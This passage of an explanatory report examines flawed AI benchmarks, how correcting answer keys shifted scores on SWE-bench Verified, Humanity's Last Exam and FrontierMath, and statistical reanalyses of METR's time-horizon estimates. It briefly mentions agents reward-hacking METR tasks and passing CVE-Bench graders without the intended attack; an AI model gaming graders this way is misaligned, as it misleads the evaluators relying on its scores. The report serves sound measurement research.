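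An expert who reads the flagged tasks should notice that nothing is wrong with them, so the method is much safer for choosing which tasks to review than for deciding which to delete. The reviewer should also check whether the flags cluster in one subject or type of task, because a cluster may mean that those tasks test a different skill rather than contain mistakes.

The method also needs results from many different models. Its accuracy on GSM8k improved as Truong and colleagues added models and developers, and they recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Few agent benchmarks have results from that many. SWE-bench Verified has well over a hundred public submissions, but many of them use the same underlying models in different scaffolds, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of submissions built on different models would.

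If every model fails a task, the method can't tell whether the test is unfair or the task is just very hard, because results that don't vary can't be correlated with anything. This would happen with the Pylint task if no model guessed or remembered the name `get_annotation`. If only a few models had seen the solution, and they weren't otherwise the strongest, their unexpected passes could reveal that the test is unfair.

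## Scores before and after a benchmark was corrected

An audit can show how many tasks have flaws, but not how much those flaws changed the scores. To measure this, evaluators can score the same models on the old and new versions of a benchmark. The comparison is less controlled than an experiment, because a revision usually changes several things at once.

The table covers two programming benchmarks or suites and three tests with answer keys. The three tests are GSM8k, Humanity's Last Exam (specialist questions from many subjects) and FrontierMath (research-level mathematics).

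| Revision | What changed | Shift in scores | Order of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench to SWE-bench Verified (2024) | Reviewers rejected 68% of the tasks they screened | GPT-4o rose from 16% to 33.2% | One model, so no ranking |
| GSM8k, original to corrected | Corrections to flawed questions | Reported as a change in rank | DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second |
| Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Verified (2026) | 1,143 of 2,500 questions revised | Seven models rose by 7.8 to 11.5 points | Held |
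| FrontierMath v1 to v2 (2026) | 135 of 350 problems corrected, 12 removed | Higher across the board | Similar |
| METR's TH1 to TH1.1 (2026) | 73 tasks added, 15 removed, 53 updated | 50% time horizons changed by −57% to +55% | Held among seven models |

### SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it with the best open-source scaffold, compared with 16% on the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's reviewers had rejected 68.3% of the tasks they screened, because a serious objection from any one of three reviewers was enough to remove a task.

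These figures allow a rough estimate of how GPT-4o did on the rejected tasks. If it passed 33.2% of the remaining 31.7%, those tasks supplied about 10.5 of its original 16 points. The other 5.5 points must have come from the rejected tasks, so it passed about 8% of them. They were much harder for GPT-4o than the remaining tasks, but they can't all have been impossible. The estimate is rough because OpenAI did not choose the final 500 tasks at random from those that remained, but included as many of the longer tasks as it could.

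Apart from removing flawed tasks, the screening also made the benchmark easier by shifting it toward shorter tasks. The share of tasks that reviewers estimated would take an experienced engineer more than an hour fell from about 22% to under 10%. A shift like this can raise a score a lot. For example, a model that passes 50% of short tasks and 10% of long ones would score 30% on an even mix and 46% on a set with 90% short tasks.

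OpenAI therefore compared scores within four bands of estimated time: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and longer. If scores had risen only because the new set had more short tasks, the scores within each band would have stayed about the same. OpenAI saw this with SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version that other researchers had made to be cheaper to run. On SWE-bench Verified, scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which contain most of the tasks.

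This is good evidence that the rise was more than a shift towards short tasks. But the bands are wide, and clearly described tasks may be easier than others of the same length, so choosing them could raise the score within a band even if few of the rejected tasks were impossible. The screening also missed many flaws, judging by the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers faulted in 2026.

### DeepSeek-R1 on GSM8k

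Truong and colleagues, who use a statistical method to find suspect questions, report that correcting GSM8k moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second highest among the models they compared.

A change that large is possible because strong models make very few real mistakes in school arithmetic, so flawed questions account for many of their failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are flawed. One model answers 99% of the sound questions correctly but fails all 50 flawed ones, and scores 94.1%. Another answers 97% of the sound questions correctly and passes 30 of the flawed ones because it happens to format its answers the way the grader accepts. It scores 95.2% and ranks higher, although it is worse at arithmetic. A small difference in formatting can be enough to make a correct answer fail, as when GSM8k's grader rejected "$7.00".

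Ranks make such changes look larger than they are. When a dozen models score within three points of each other, correcting 1% of the questions can move a model several places. The result is good evidence that the flaws had affected DeepSeek-R1 more than its rivals, but DeepSeek-R1's accuracy may not have changed much.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Estimates of the error rate in Humanity's Last Exam vary widely. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, estimated that published research contradicted the reference answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, responded with its own checks and put the error rate at 18%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 without changes, revising 1,143, and classifying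 the remaining 689 as uncertain.

Fewer than 1,143 errors affected scores, because some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the worked solution, which graders normally ignore. Zhai and colleagues separately report results for questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 points on those questions and 9.95 points overall. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95/38.04 of the set, or about 26%. The calculation gives the same share for five of the seven models reported. This share lies between the two earlier estimates, although those estimates don't cover the same questions and the uncertain questions could raise the share.

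The review had two stages. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, while several AI models each attempted the question eight times. Internal experts then weighed the outside experts' judgments and the models' attempts. If a question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models could suggest others, and internal experts chose the final version. They tried to make the smallest edit that would fix the error without changing what the question tested.

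Zhai and colleagues scored models on the text-only questions and averaged five attempts at each.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.42% | 48.2% | 18.99% | 48.93% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.95% | 46.8% | 20.03% | 50.16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.35% | 43.3% | 14.44% | 52.48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.00% | 38.8% | 14.20% | 48.16% |
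| Qwen3-Max | 30.00% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.90% | 36.4% | 7.87% | 47.45% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.94% | 29.0% | 8.25% | 43.07% |

No model overtook another on the full exam, although Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max had been tied before the correction. The paper's text and table give different figures for several gains, in one case a full point apart, so the smaller differences between models mean little. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen3-Max, but that model's gain was not unusual.

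The repaired questions were easier than the others, especially for the weaker models. Calculated with the 26% share, Grok 4.1's score was about 24% on the questions that kept their wording and answer and 43% on the repaired ones. Gemini 3 Pro's scores were about 48% and 49%. The seven models' scores spanned about 24 points on the unchanged questions and 9 on the repaired ones.

The uncertain questions can't fully explain why Grok comes so much closer to Gemini on the repaired questions. If many of the uncertain questions are impossible, they lower every model's score on the unchanged questions by the same proportion, which doesn't change the ratio between Grok's score and Gemini's. A more likely explanation is that reviewers find errors most readily in questions that they or the models can solve. Repaired questions would then be easier on average, and errors in the hardest questions would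 remain.

The use of models in the review could also have influenced the new answers. A question drew attention when the models' answers differed from the reference answer, and experts may sometimes have accepted a plausible answer that many models shared. All the models would then do similarly well on the repaired questions. The experts made the final decision, so there is no proof that this happened. Specialists could determine whether it did by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing the models' answers.

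One revision shows how a correction can change what a question tests. In speculative decoding, a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model is used for both. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics processors round numbers differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. The original answer could be correct on real hardware, so whether it was an error depends on whether the question was about the algorithm or about running it. The new answer is also easier for a model to find in a textbook.

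Zhai and colleagues cite improved calibration as further support for their revisions. Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell 35 points, from 63 to 28, while its accuracy rose 38 points. Gemini's error fell 29 points while its accuracy rose 30. The models had been very confident in answers marked wrong under the old key, so accepting more of those answers reduces the error almost automatically. The improved calibration is therefore largely the same evidence as the higher scores.

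The confidence ratings alone are more informative because they don't depend on the answer key. On questions with a faulty problem statement, average confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after the repair. The repair could have raised confidence by making the wording clearer or by making the question easier.

The 689 uncertain questions are more than a quarter of the exam. Zhai and colleagues put a question in this group when experts disagreed, or when settling it would take unusual assumptions, outside references or expertise they didn't have. They found such questions especially common in physics, engineering and the humanities. The highest possible score would be about 72% if every uncertain question were impossible, and close to 100% if all of them were sound. A model that levelled off at 75% could therefore have reached the exam's limit or still have a quarter of it left to solve.

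### FrontierMath v2

In 2024, when FrontierMath was new, Epoch AI's second reviews of a random subsample found errors in about 5% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released version 2 of the benchmark after finding "small but critical errors" in 42% of the problems, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in Tiers 1–3, the main set, leaving 295. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it corrected 12 and removed 7, leaving 43. The changelog doesn't explain how the auditors found the errors, so the gap between 5% and 42% could come from a more thorough review, a broader definition of error, or both.

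Epoch AI reports that scores rose across the board and that model rankings stayed similar. It gives v2 scores for Claude Fable 5, which led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, but no v1 scores. Based on the counts of flawed problems, Fable 5 would have scored about 50% on the old Tiers 1–3 and 55% on the old Tier 4 if every flawed problem rejected correct answers and the model solved the sound problems at its v2 rates. The correction could therefore have raised the score of a model this strong by more than 30 points, though the increase would be smaller if some of the errors didn't affect the grading.

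Removing problems changes scores more in Tier 4 because the set is small. If a model passed 25 of the original 50 problems and failed the seven that were later dropped, its score would rise from 50% to 58%. In Tiers 1–3, removing five failed problems would raise a score of 50% by less than one percentage point.

Fable 5's result also provides a check on the corrected answers. Epoch scores models on the private problems. Tiers 1–3 have 285 of these, so a score of 87% means about 248 correct answers. The update left at most 172 of the 285 unchanged, so Fable 5 must have matched the reference answers to at least 75 corrected problems, even allowing for rounding in the published score.

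Matching that many answers by luck is very unlikely, because each answer is a Python function that must return a particular value, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The agreement is strong evidence that well over half of the corrected problems now have sound answers, provided the auditors didn't take those answers from Fable 5 or a closely related model.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. If its models had learned wrong reference answers from that part, they would have scored higher on v1 and lost the advantage when Epoch corrected the answers. The rankings stayed similar after the correction, which is weak evidence against a large effect of this kind. It doesn't rule out exposure to the unchanged problems, which would have helped the models equally on both versions.

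### From TH1 to TH1.1

METR's January 2026 revision of its task suite lowered the estimated 50% time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones.

| Model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
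| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

The seven models stayed in the same order. All but one of the new estimates lie inside the old 95% confidence intervals. The exception is the later GPT-4, whose new estimate of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. As in the platform comparison, falling inside the intervals is weak evidence of agreement, because the intervals allow for a completely new draw of tasks, whereas METR kept 155 of the original 170.

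METR attributes the shifts mainly to the changed tasks and random noise, and less to its new software platform. Its platform tests support this, because switching from the old tasks to the new ones lowered GPT-4o's horizon and raised o3's on both platforms. The new platform can't explain the 35% fall for the March version of GPT-4, because METR ran that model only on the old one.

The older models' losses and newer models' gains made progress look faster. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time for horizons fell from 165 days to 131. At the new rate, horizons grow to about 6.9 times their length in a year, compared with about 4.6 times at the old rate. For models released since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. METR re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models that had TH1 horizons, so part of the difference may come from which models it included.

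Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time is 196 days with either suite. This agreement is only partly reassuring, because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and used their old estimates in both trends.

METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Weaker models' horizons will fall if the short tasks in TH1.1 are harder for models than those in TH1, and stronger models' horizons will rise if the long tasks are easier. METR had no rigid rule for selecting tasks, so such a difference could easily have arisen unintentionally.

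Repaired graders would produce the same pattern because, by the misclassification formula, removing both false passes and false failures lowers weak models' scores and raises strong models' scores. METR says it generally changed or dropped tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could easily reward-hack them. These problems cause false passes and false failures. The suite's totals can't show how much of the shift came from such repairs and how much from a different mix of tasks.

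The repairs explain some of the score changes more easily than others. GPT-5 may well have lost points to confusing instructions and faulty scoring. The fall in the GPT-4 versions' scores is harder to attribute to reward hacking, because finding a weakness in a grader takes some skill and these were the weakest models in the table. A lenient grader or harder new tasks are more likely explanations.

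METR also revised the human completion times of 26 existing tasks, which can change a model's time horizon even if every pass and failure stays the same. If METR decides that a task takes people six hours instead of three, any model that passes it gets credit for a longer task. If it raised the times mostly for tasks that only strong models pass, the strong models' horizons would rise and the weak models' would barely change.

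The percentages for the GPT-4 versions also exaggerate how much their measured ability changed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly changes for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises fairly steadily outside that range. Both GPT-4 versions have horizons in that range on both suites, so even a fall of more than half may correspond to a small difference in ability. GPT-5's horizon is well above 30 minutes, so its 55% rise reflects a larger change.

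TH1.1 made estimates for the strongest models more precise. METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The upper limit of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times, but the new interval still ran from under 3 hours to more than 12 hours.

### TH2 and judgment tasks

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next set of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update covers public models' ability to speed up AI research and development and includes a capability index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon.

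Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that others are more open-ended. METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

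These additions make TH2 a much larger revision than TH1.1. A suite with more open-ended work measures a broader ability, so a lower estimate on TH2 would not show that TH1.1 had overrated a model. Longer tasks are useful because strong models can fail some of them, and estimating a time horizon requires some failures. But the times humans would take on these tasks are estimates, and a consistent error in them would affect the strongest models most. If METR overestimated the length of all the very long tasks by half, the horizons of models near the top of the suite would be up to 50% too long and those of older models would hardly change, so the trend would look too steep.

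The open-ended tasks need different graders too. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. What this shows about the models depends on how often the same staff would consider a human colleague's design useful. In METR's patch study, for example, maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, a result that is easier to interpret because it includes a human comparison.

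Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. He also said a fuller understanding would take much more research.

### Why corrected answer keys mostly raise scores

The corrections to Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath raised all or nearly all reported scores. This could mean that the reviewers looked only for errors that hurt the models, but even a balanced audit should raise scores when problems have exact answers, because a faulty key causes many false failures and very few false passes. For example, if the correct answer is 48 and the key lists 46, every model that solves the problem fails, while a model that gets it wrong passes only if it answers 46.

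If this explanation is right, corrections should also lower scores when the grader is too easy to satisfy. This happened with CVE-Bench, where success rates fell after Zhu and colleagues removed ways to pass without the intended attack. In METR's suite, where tasks had problems of both kinds, some time horizons rose and others fell. The direction of a correction seems to depend on how the grader works, and not simply on a wish to make models look better.

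Reviewers may search harder for errors where models disagree with the answer key. Zhai and colleagues did this to some extent. Their experts examined every question, but the models' attempts highlighted strong disagreements with the key. That check does not flag questions where a model reaches the listed answer by faulty reasoning, so the search was partly one-sided.

A two-sided audit can show whether the search accounts for most of the rise in scores. The two-sided audit of CMT-Benchmark still raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 26 points, which is some evidence that the search does not, although that benchmark is small. Fable 5's agreement with so many of FrontierMath's corrected answers is further evidence.

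Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.8% on Humanity's Last Exam after the correction, 8.8 points more than before. False passes that the reviewers missed would have to make up almost a quarter of its passes to cancel that gain. This is hard to believe because the questions have exact answers.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions could account for some of the 8.8 points. If a quarter of the questions had five options, a model that knew the answers to 40% of them and guessed at the rest would gain only about 3 points from guessing. Even a flawless answer key would not remove those points.

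The sizes of the gains fit the innocent explanation less well. If false failures were spread evenly, correcting them would help the strongest models most. On Humanity's Last Exam, the two leading models gained the least. They had passed about a fifth of the original versions of the changed questions, compared with about 8% for the two weakest models. Some of those passes may have been on questions with harmless errors. In other cases, the model may have given the same wrong answer as the answer key, either because it made the same mistake as the question's author or because it had seen the key.

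For each model, Zhai and colleagues could count the passes that became failures and the failures that became passes. If the leading models had been matching the benchmark's wrong answers, they would have lost more passes than the weaker models. If almost no passes became failures, the original errors rarely raised any model's score, and the leading models' smaller gains would need another explanation, such as repaired questions that were unusually easy for the weaker models.

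## Reanalyses of METR's time-horizon data

METR publishes the results of its individual runs, so researchers can reanalyze the same runs and see how much the estimated time horizons change. Any change then comes from the analysis, not from luck in new attempts or a different mix of tasks. Both METR staff and outside researchers have done such reanalyses.

### METR's formula

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls along an S-shaped logistic curve as tasks get longer. The version that METR sets out in its March 2026 analysis is equivalent to

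p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human time. The two parameters, *h* and *β*, differ from model to model. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast success falls with length. Doubling a task's length from *h* cuts the chance of success from 50% to 33% if *β* is 1, but only to 41% if *β* is 0.5.

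To get the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8. Then (*t*/*h*)^*β* must equal 1/4, which gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours has an 80% horizon of 2 hours if its slope is 1, but only 48 minutes if its slope is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.6.

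For each model, METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so 16 related tasks count as much as 4 unrelated ones.

The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a model starts passing some very long tasks, its curve becomes shallower and its 80% horizon can fall, even though it is no worse at short tasks. In its January 2026 notes on the method, METR describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

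### The regularisation mistake

Regularisation means adding a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values, usually to stop a statistical model from following noise. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software chose *h* and *β* to maximise

10 × (fit to the data) − β²

The penalty grows with the slope, so every fitted curve was slightly shallower than the data warranted. METR did not intend this, and the effect on the 50% horizon depended on how capable the AI model was.

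A strong model passes most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the upper part of its curve. If those results fix its success rate on two-hour tasks at 80%, a shallower curve gives a longer 50% horizon because it takes longer to fall to 50%. The horizon is 2 hours × 4^(1/*β*), where *β* is the slope, so it is 11.3 hours with a slope of 0.8 and 12.7 hours with a slope of 0.75.

A weak model fails most of the suite, so its results mainly determine the low-success part of its fitted curve. If those results fix its success rate on 20-minute tasks at 20%, the same change in slope lowers its 50% horizon from about 3.5 minutes to 3.1. The penalty therefore raised the 50% horizons of strong models, tended to lower those of weak models, and had less effect on those in between. It generally lowered 80% horizons for all models.

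METR fixed the mistake by changing the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is especially sensitive to changes like this because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. A model with a horizon of a few minutes has hundreds of results on either side of its 50% point, but Opus 4.6 has few tasks beyond that point and solved some of the hardest, so its estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours. The central estimate was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

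### Failures on very short tasks

Models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and a logistic curve fits these failures poorly. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 1, the formula predicts one failure in about 720 attempts at a one-minute task. With a slope of 0.6, it predicts one in about 53. If the model fails one attempt in 50, the data are extremely improbable under the steeper curve. Fitting therefore produces a shallower curve, which raises a strong model's 50% horizon, as the penalty did.

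METR tested this by replacing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Although the new results were strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially.

A false failure on a short task lowers a model's pass rate but can raise its time horizon if the model is near the edge of the suite. Repairing the task could then lower that model's horizon. Anyone who judged the correction by its effect on the time horizon would be wrong about the direction of the original error.

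METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the curve. One allowed a 0.5% chance of failure even on the easiest tasks. Another used a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis, the statistics of time until death or failure. Others gave every model the same slope or took a rolling average of success rates. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

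METR compared the curves by repeatedly leaving out one family of tasks, fitting each curve to the rest and predicting the missing results. The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted them best. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published figure. The curve's accuracy is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, though not a decisive one, because the test averages over all the models and most of their results are on tasks much shorter than eight hours.

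### Errors in the human times

The formula treats each task's length as exact, but METR either timed a few people doing the task or estimated the length. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. When nobody completed the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take, sometimes with an expert's help.

To measure the error, METR modelled each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by random, lognormal noise. The logarithm of this noise has a standard deviation of 0.78, so 80% of individual times are within a factor of e^(1.28 × 0.78), or about 2.7, of the true length. Averaging four people's times halves the standard deviation and reduces the factor to about 1.6. For researchers' estimates, the standard deviation is 1.05 and the factor is nearly 4.

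Many of the long tasks have estimated completion times rather than times measured from people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks in TH1.1 with measured times, excluding the suite's very short tasks, and none of those times exceeds 18.5 hours. Some estimates look plainly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* is by someone who designed a task for HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's suite. METR's data list the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

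Random errors like these don't cancel out among the suite's longest tasks. A task labelled as 20 hours may really take that long, or it may take 8 hours and have been overestimated. Since the suite has few very long tasks, overestimates of moderately long tasks probably outnumber underestimates of even longer ones. A strong model that passes an 8-hour task labelled as 20 hours gets too much credit, which raises its 50% horizon.

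The errors also mix long tasks in with short ones. If a task that takes three hours has a recorded length of 40 minutes, models will fail it more often than they fail tasks that do take 40 minutes. These failures lower the success rate among apparently short tasks, and therefore the 80% horizon.

As a simple check, METR capped every task's length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some horizons remained above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the long horizons. The cap is a crude correction because it also shortens tasks that really take longer than eight hours and doesn't correct a two-hour task labelled as six hours.

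### Adding noise to estimate its effect

Removing the errors from METR's task lengths would require knowing the true lengths. A method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, instead adds more error to the lengths and uses the effect to estimate what the results would be without any error.

METR first added random noise to the recorded lengths, in proportion to the error it thought they already contained. At each noise level, it made 200 altered copies of the data and calculated the time horizon for each. It then fitted the curve

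horizon with added noise / original horizon = e^(gλ)

where *λ* is the amount of added noise and *g* is how strongly the horizon responds to it. The original data correspond to *λ* = 0. At *λ* = 1, the added noise has as much variance as the noise already there. Noise-free data would correspond to *λ* = −1, which no simulation can reach, so METR extended the curve back to that point.

For Opus 4.6, the method reduced the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. This implies a *g* of about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance would raise the horizon by about 57% in a typical simulation. METR repeated the calculation with several other curves.

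| Curve | 50% horizon before adjustment | After adjustment | Change | 80% horizon after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7h 38m | −36% | 1h 16m |
| Logistic with a 0.5% chance of failing easy tasks | about 11.2 hours | 7h 4m | −37% | 1h 25m |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | about 8.4 hours | 7h 51m | −6% | 1h 30m |
| Weibull | about 11.2 hours | 6h 49m | −39% | 1h 14m |

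The adjusted 50% horizons are much closer together than the originals. This suggests that much of the disagreement between the curves arose because noise in the task lengths affected each curve differently. The closer agreement doesn't confirm the adjusted value of seven or eight hours, because all four rows rely on the same assumptions about the size and form of the noise.

The size of the effect is also very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thought the data already contained, Opus 4.6's horizon rose by between 0% and 150% in 95% of simulations. METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% for the best models. For models before Opus 4.5, the adjustment made little difference to 50% horizons, which is consistent with the problem being worst at the edge of the suite.

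SIMEX corrects only for random errors. If every recorded time is too short because METR left out the people who struggled most, adding random noise won't reveal that bias.

### Counting failed human attempts

METR excludes failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, people succeeded on 61% of their attempts at HCAST tasks, and 110 of the 189 tasks had at least one success. Dropping the failures probably makes the recorded lengths too short, since people who fail have often spent a long time on the task.

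Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the successful attempts is about 2.4 hours. If the third person would eventually have finished, but only after more than six hours, the geometric mean for all three would be over 3.3 hours, at least 35% longer. Survival analysis can include the third attempt by treating six hours as a lower bound on the time that person needed.

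METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length. For example, someone who fails after an hour because they misread the instructions hasn't shown that the task takes longer than an hour. METR acknowledges that including the failures would increase its estimates of task length.

In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), ErnestScribbler estimated the size of this effect. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler is a pseudonym, and AI wrote practically all the code, but the code and its documentation are public.

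Doubling times can stay stable while horizons move because the formula contains task length only as the ratio *t*/*h*. If every task takes 40% longer than METR recorded, every horizon rises by 40% and every success rate stays the same. On a logarithmic chart, all the points move up by the same distance and the slope of the trend doesn't change. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

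The level of the horizons therefore depends partly on whose completion times METR uses and how it averages them. The professionals it timed were skilled, but METR says that top engineers at AI companies would be faster, so using their times would shorten the estimate for every task. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the average task estimate by about 25%. Neither choice is an error, as long as METR applies it consistently.

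The trend changes if the error in recorded task lengths grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose the best models' measured horizon doubles six times, from 4 minutes to 256. If the short tasks have the right lengths but the long ones take twice as long as recorded, the true horizon doubles seven times in the same period, so the doubling time is a seventh shorter. ErnestScribbler raises this possibility because METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

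METR argues that even this kind of error wouldn't affect the long-run doubling time much, because its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. It is less confident about short periods. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that if the estimates for long tasks are systematically wrong, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

### Whether the two corrections can be combined

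The SIMEX correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, and the failed-attempt correction raises horizons by 28–47%. Multiplying the two changes isn't a valid way to combine them. It gives a horizon of about 9.8 to 11.2 hours, close to the published 12, but this isn't evidence that the errors nearly cancel out.

Both corrections start from the same human times. METR used the differences between successful attempts to decide how much noise to simulate. Including failed attempts would change the estimated length of many tasks, the spread between people and the number of attempts used to estimate each length. METR would then need to simulate a different amount of noise.

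The two corrections may also imply opposite changes to the lengths of the same long tasks. People fail hard tasks more often, so counting failures probably increases the estimated length of many long tasks. SIMEX lowers the horizon partly because some of the tasks labelled as longest are probably shorter than their labels. A task may have both errors, and a percentage averaged over the whole suite can't show which is larger. The 28–47% range also covers many models, whereas the 36% applies to Opus 4.6, which is unusually sensitive to noise.

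A sound model would combine successful attempts, failed attempts and researchers' estimates, each with its own uncertainty, to estimate task lengths and time horizons together. The data would need to include the reason for each failed attempt, so that giving up out of boredom didn't count the same as running out of time. METR lists accounting for failed attempts and fully Bayesian modelling among the changes it couldn't make for its March analysis. Without such a model, the evidence supports a wider range for Opus 4.6's time horizon but not a new best estimate.

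### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption in their October 2026 reanalysis of TH1.1. Their first statistical model replaces METR's straight line with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

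Here *α* is the AI model's ability, and the function *f* converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR's formula is the special case in which *f* is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian required only that *f* never decrease as tasks get longer, and they used the same *f* and *β* for every AI model.

Their second statistical model lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. It is an item-response model, which estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. Each task's difficulty is the value *f* predicts from its length, plus one adjustment for its family and another for the task itself.

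In both versions, *f* is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. The flatness could mean that longer tasks in that range are no harder for AI, or that human time is a poor guide to difficulty there.

Nguyen and Fithian checked their curves by predicting results on task families they had left out of the fit. On average, both of their statistical models beat a logistic curve with a shared slope on all 12 measures of accuracy they used. Most of the gain came from six AI models with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates for these six fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest AI models, the old and new curves are nearly the same, so the spline does little to settle whether Opus 4.6's horizon is 7 hours or 12.

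Despite the flat region, METR's chart may be a good record of general ability on these tasks, even where its values in minutes are misleading. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the ability scores from their second model, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). Their own new horizons matched the published ones less closely. The flat region covers only part of the suite, while each ability score depends on an AI model's results on every task.

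This agreement may not last if METR adds tasks longer than 30 hours. Difficulty for AI could level off or rise steeply beyond that length, and METR's formula couldn't show either change because it assumes a straight line.

### Repeated runs of the same task

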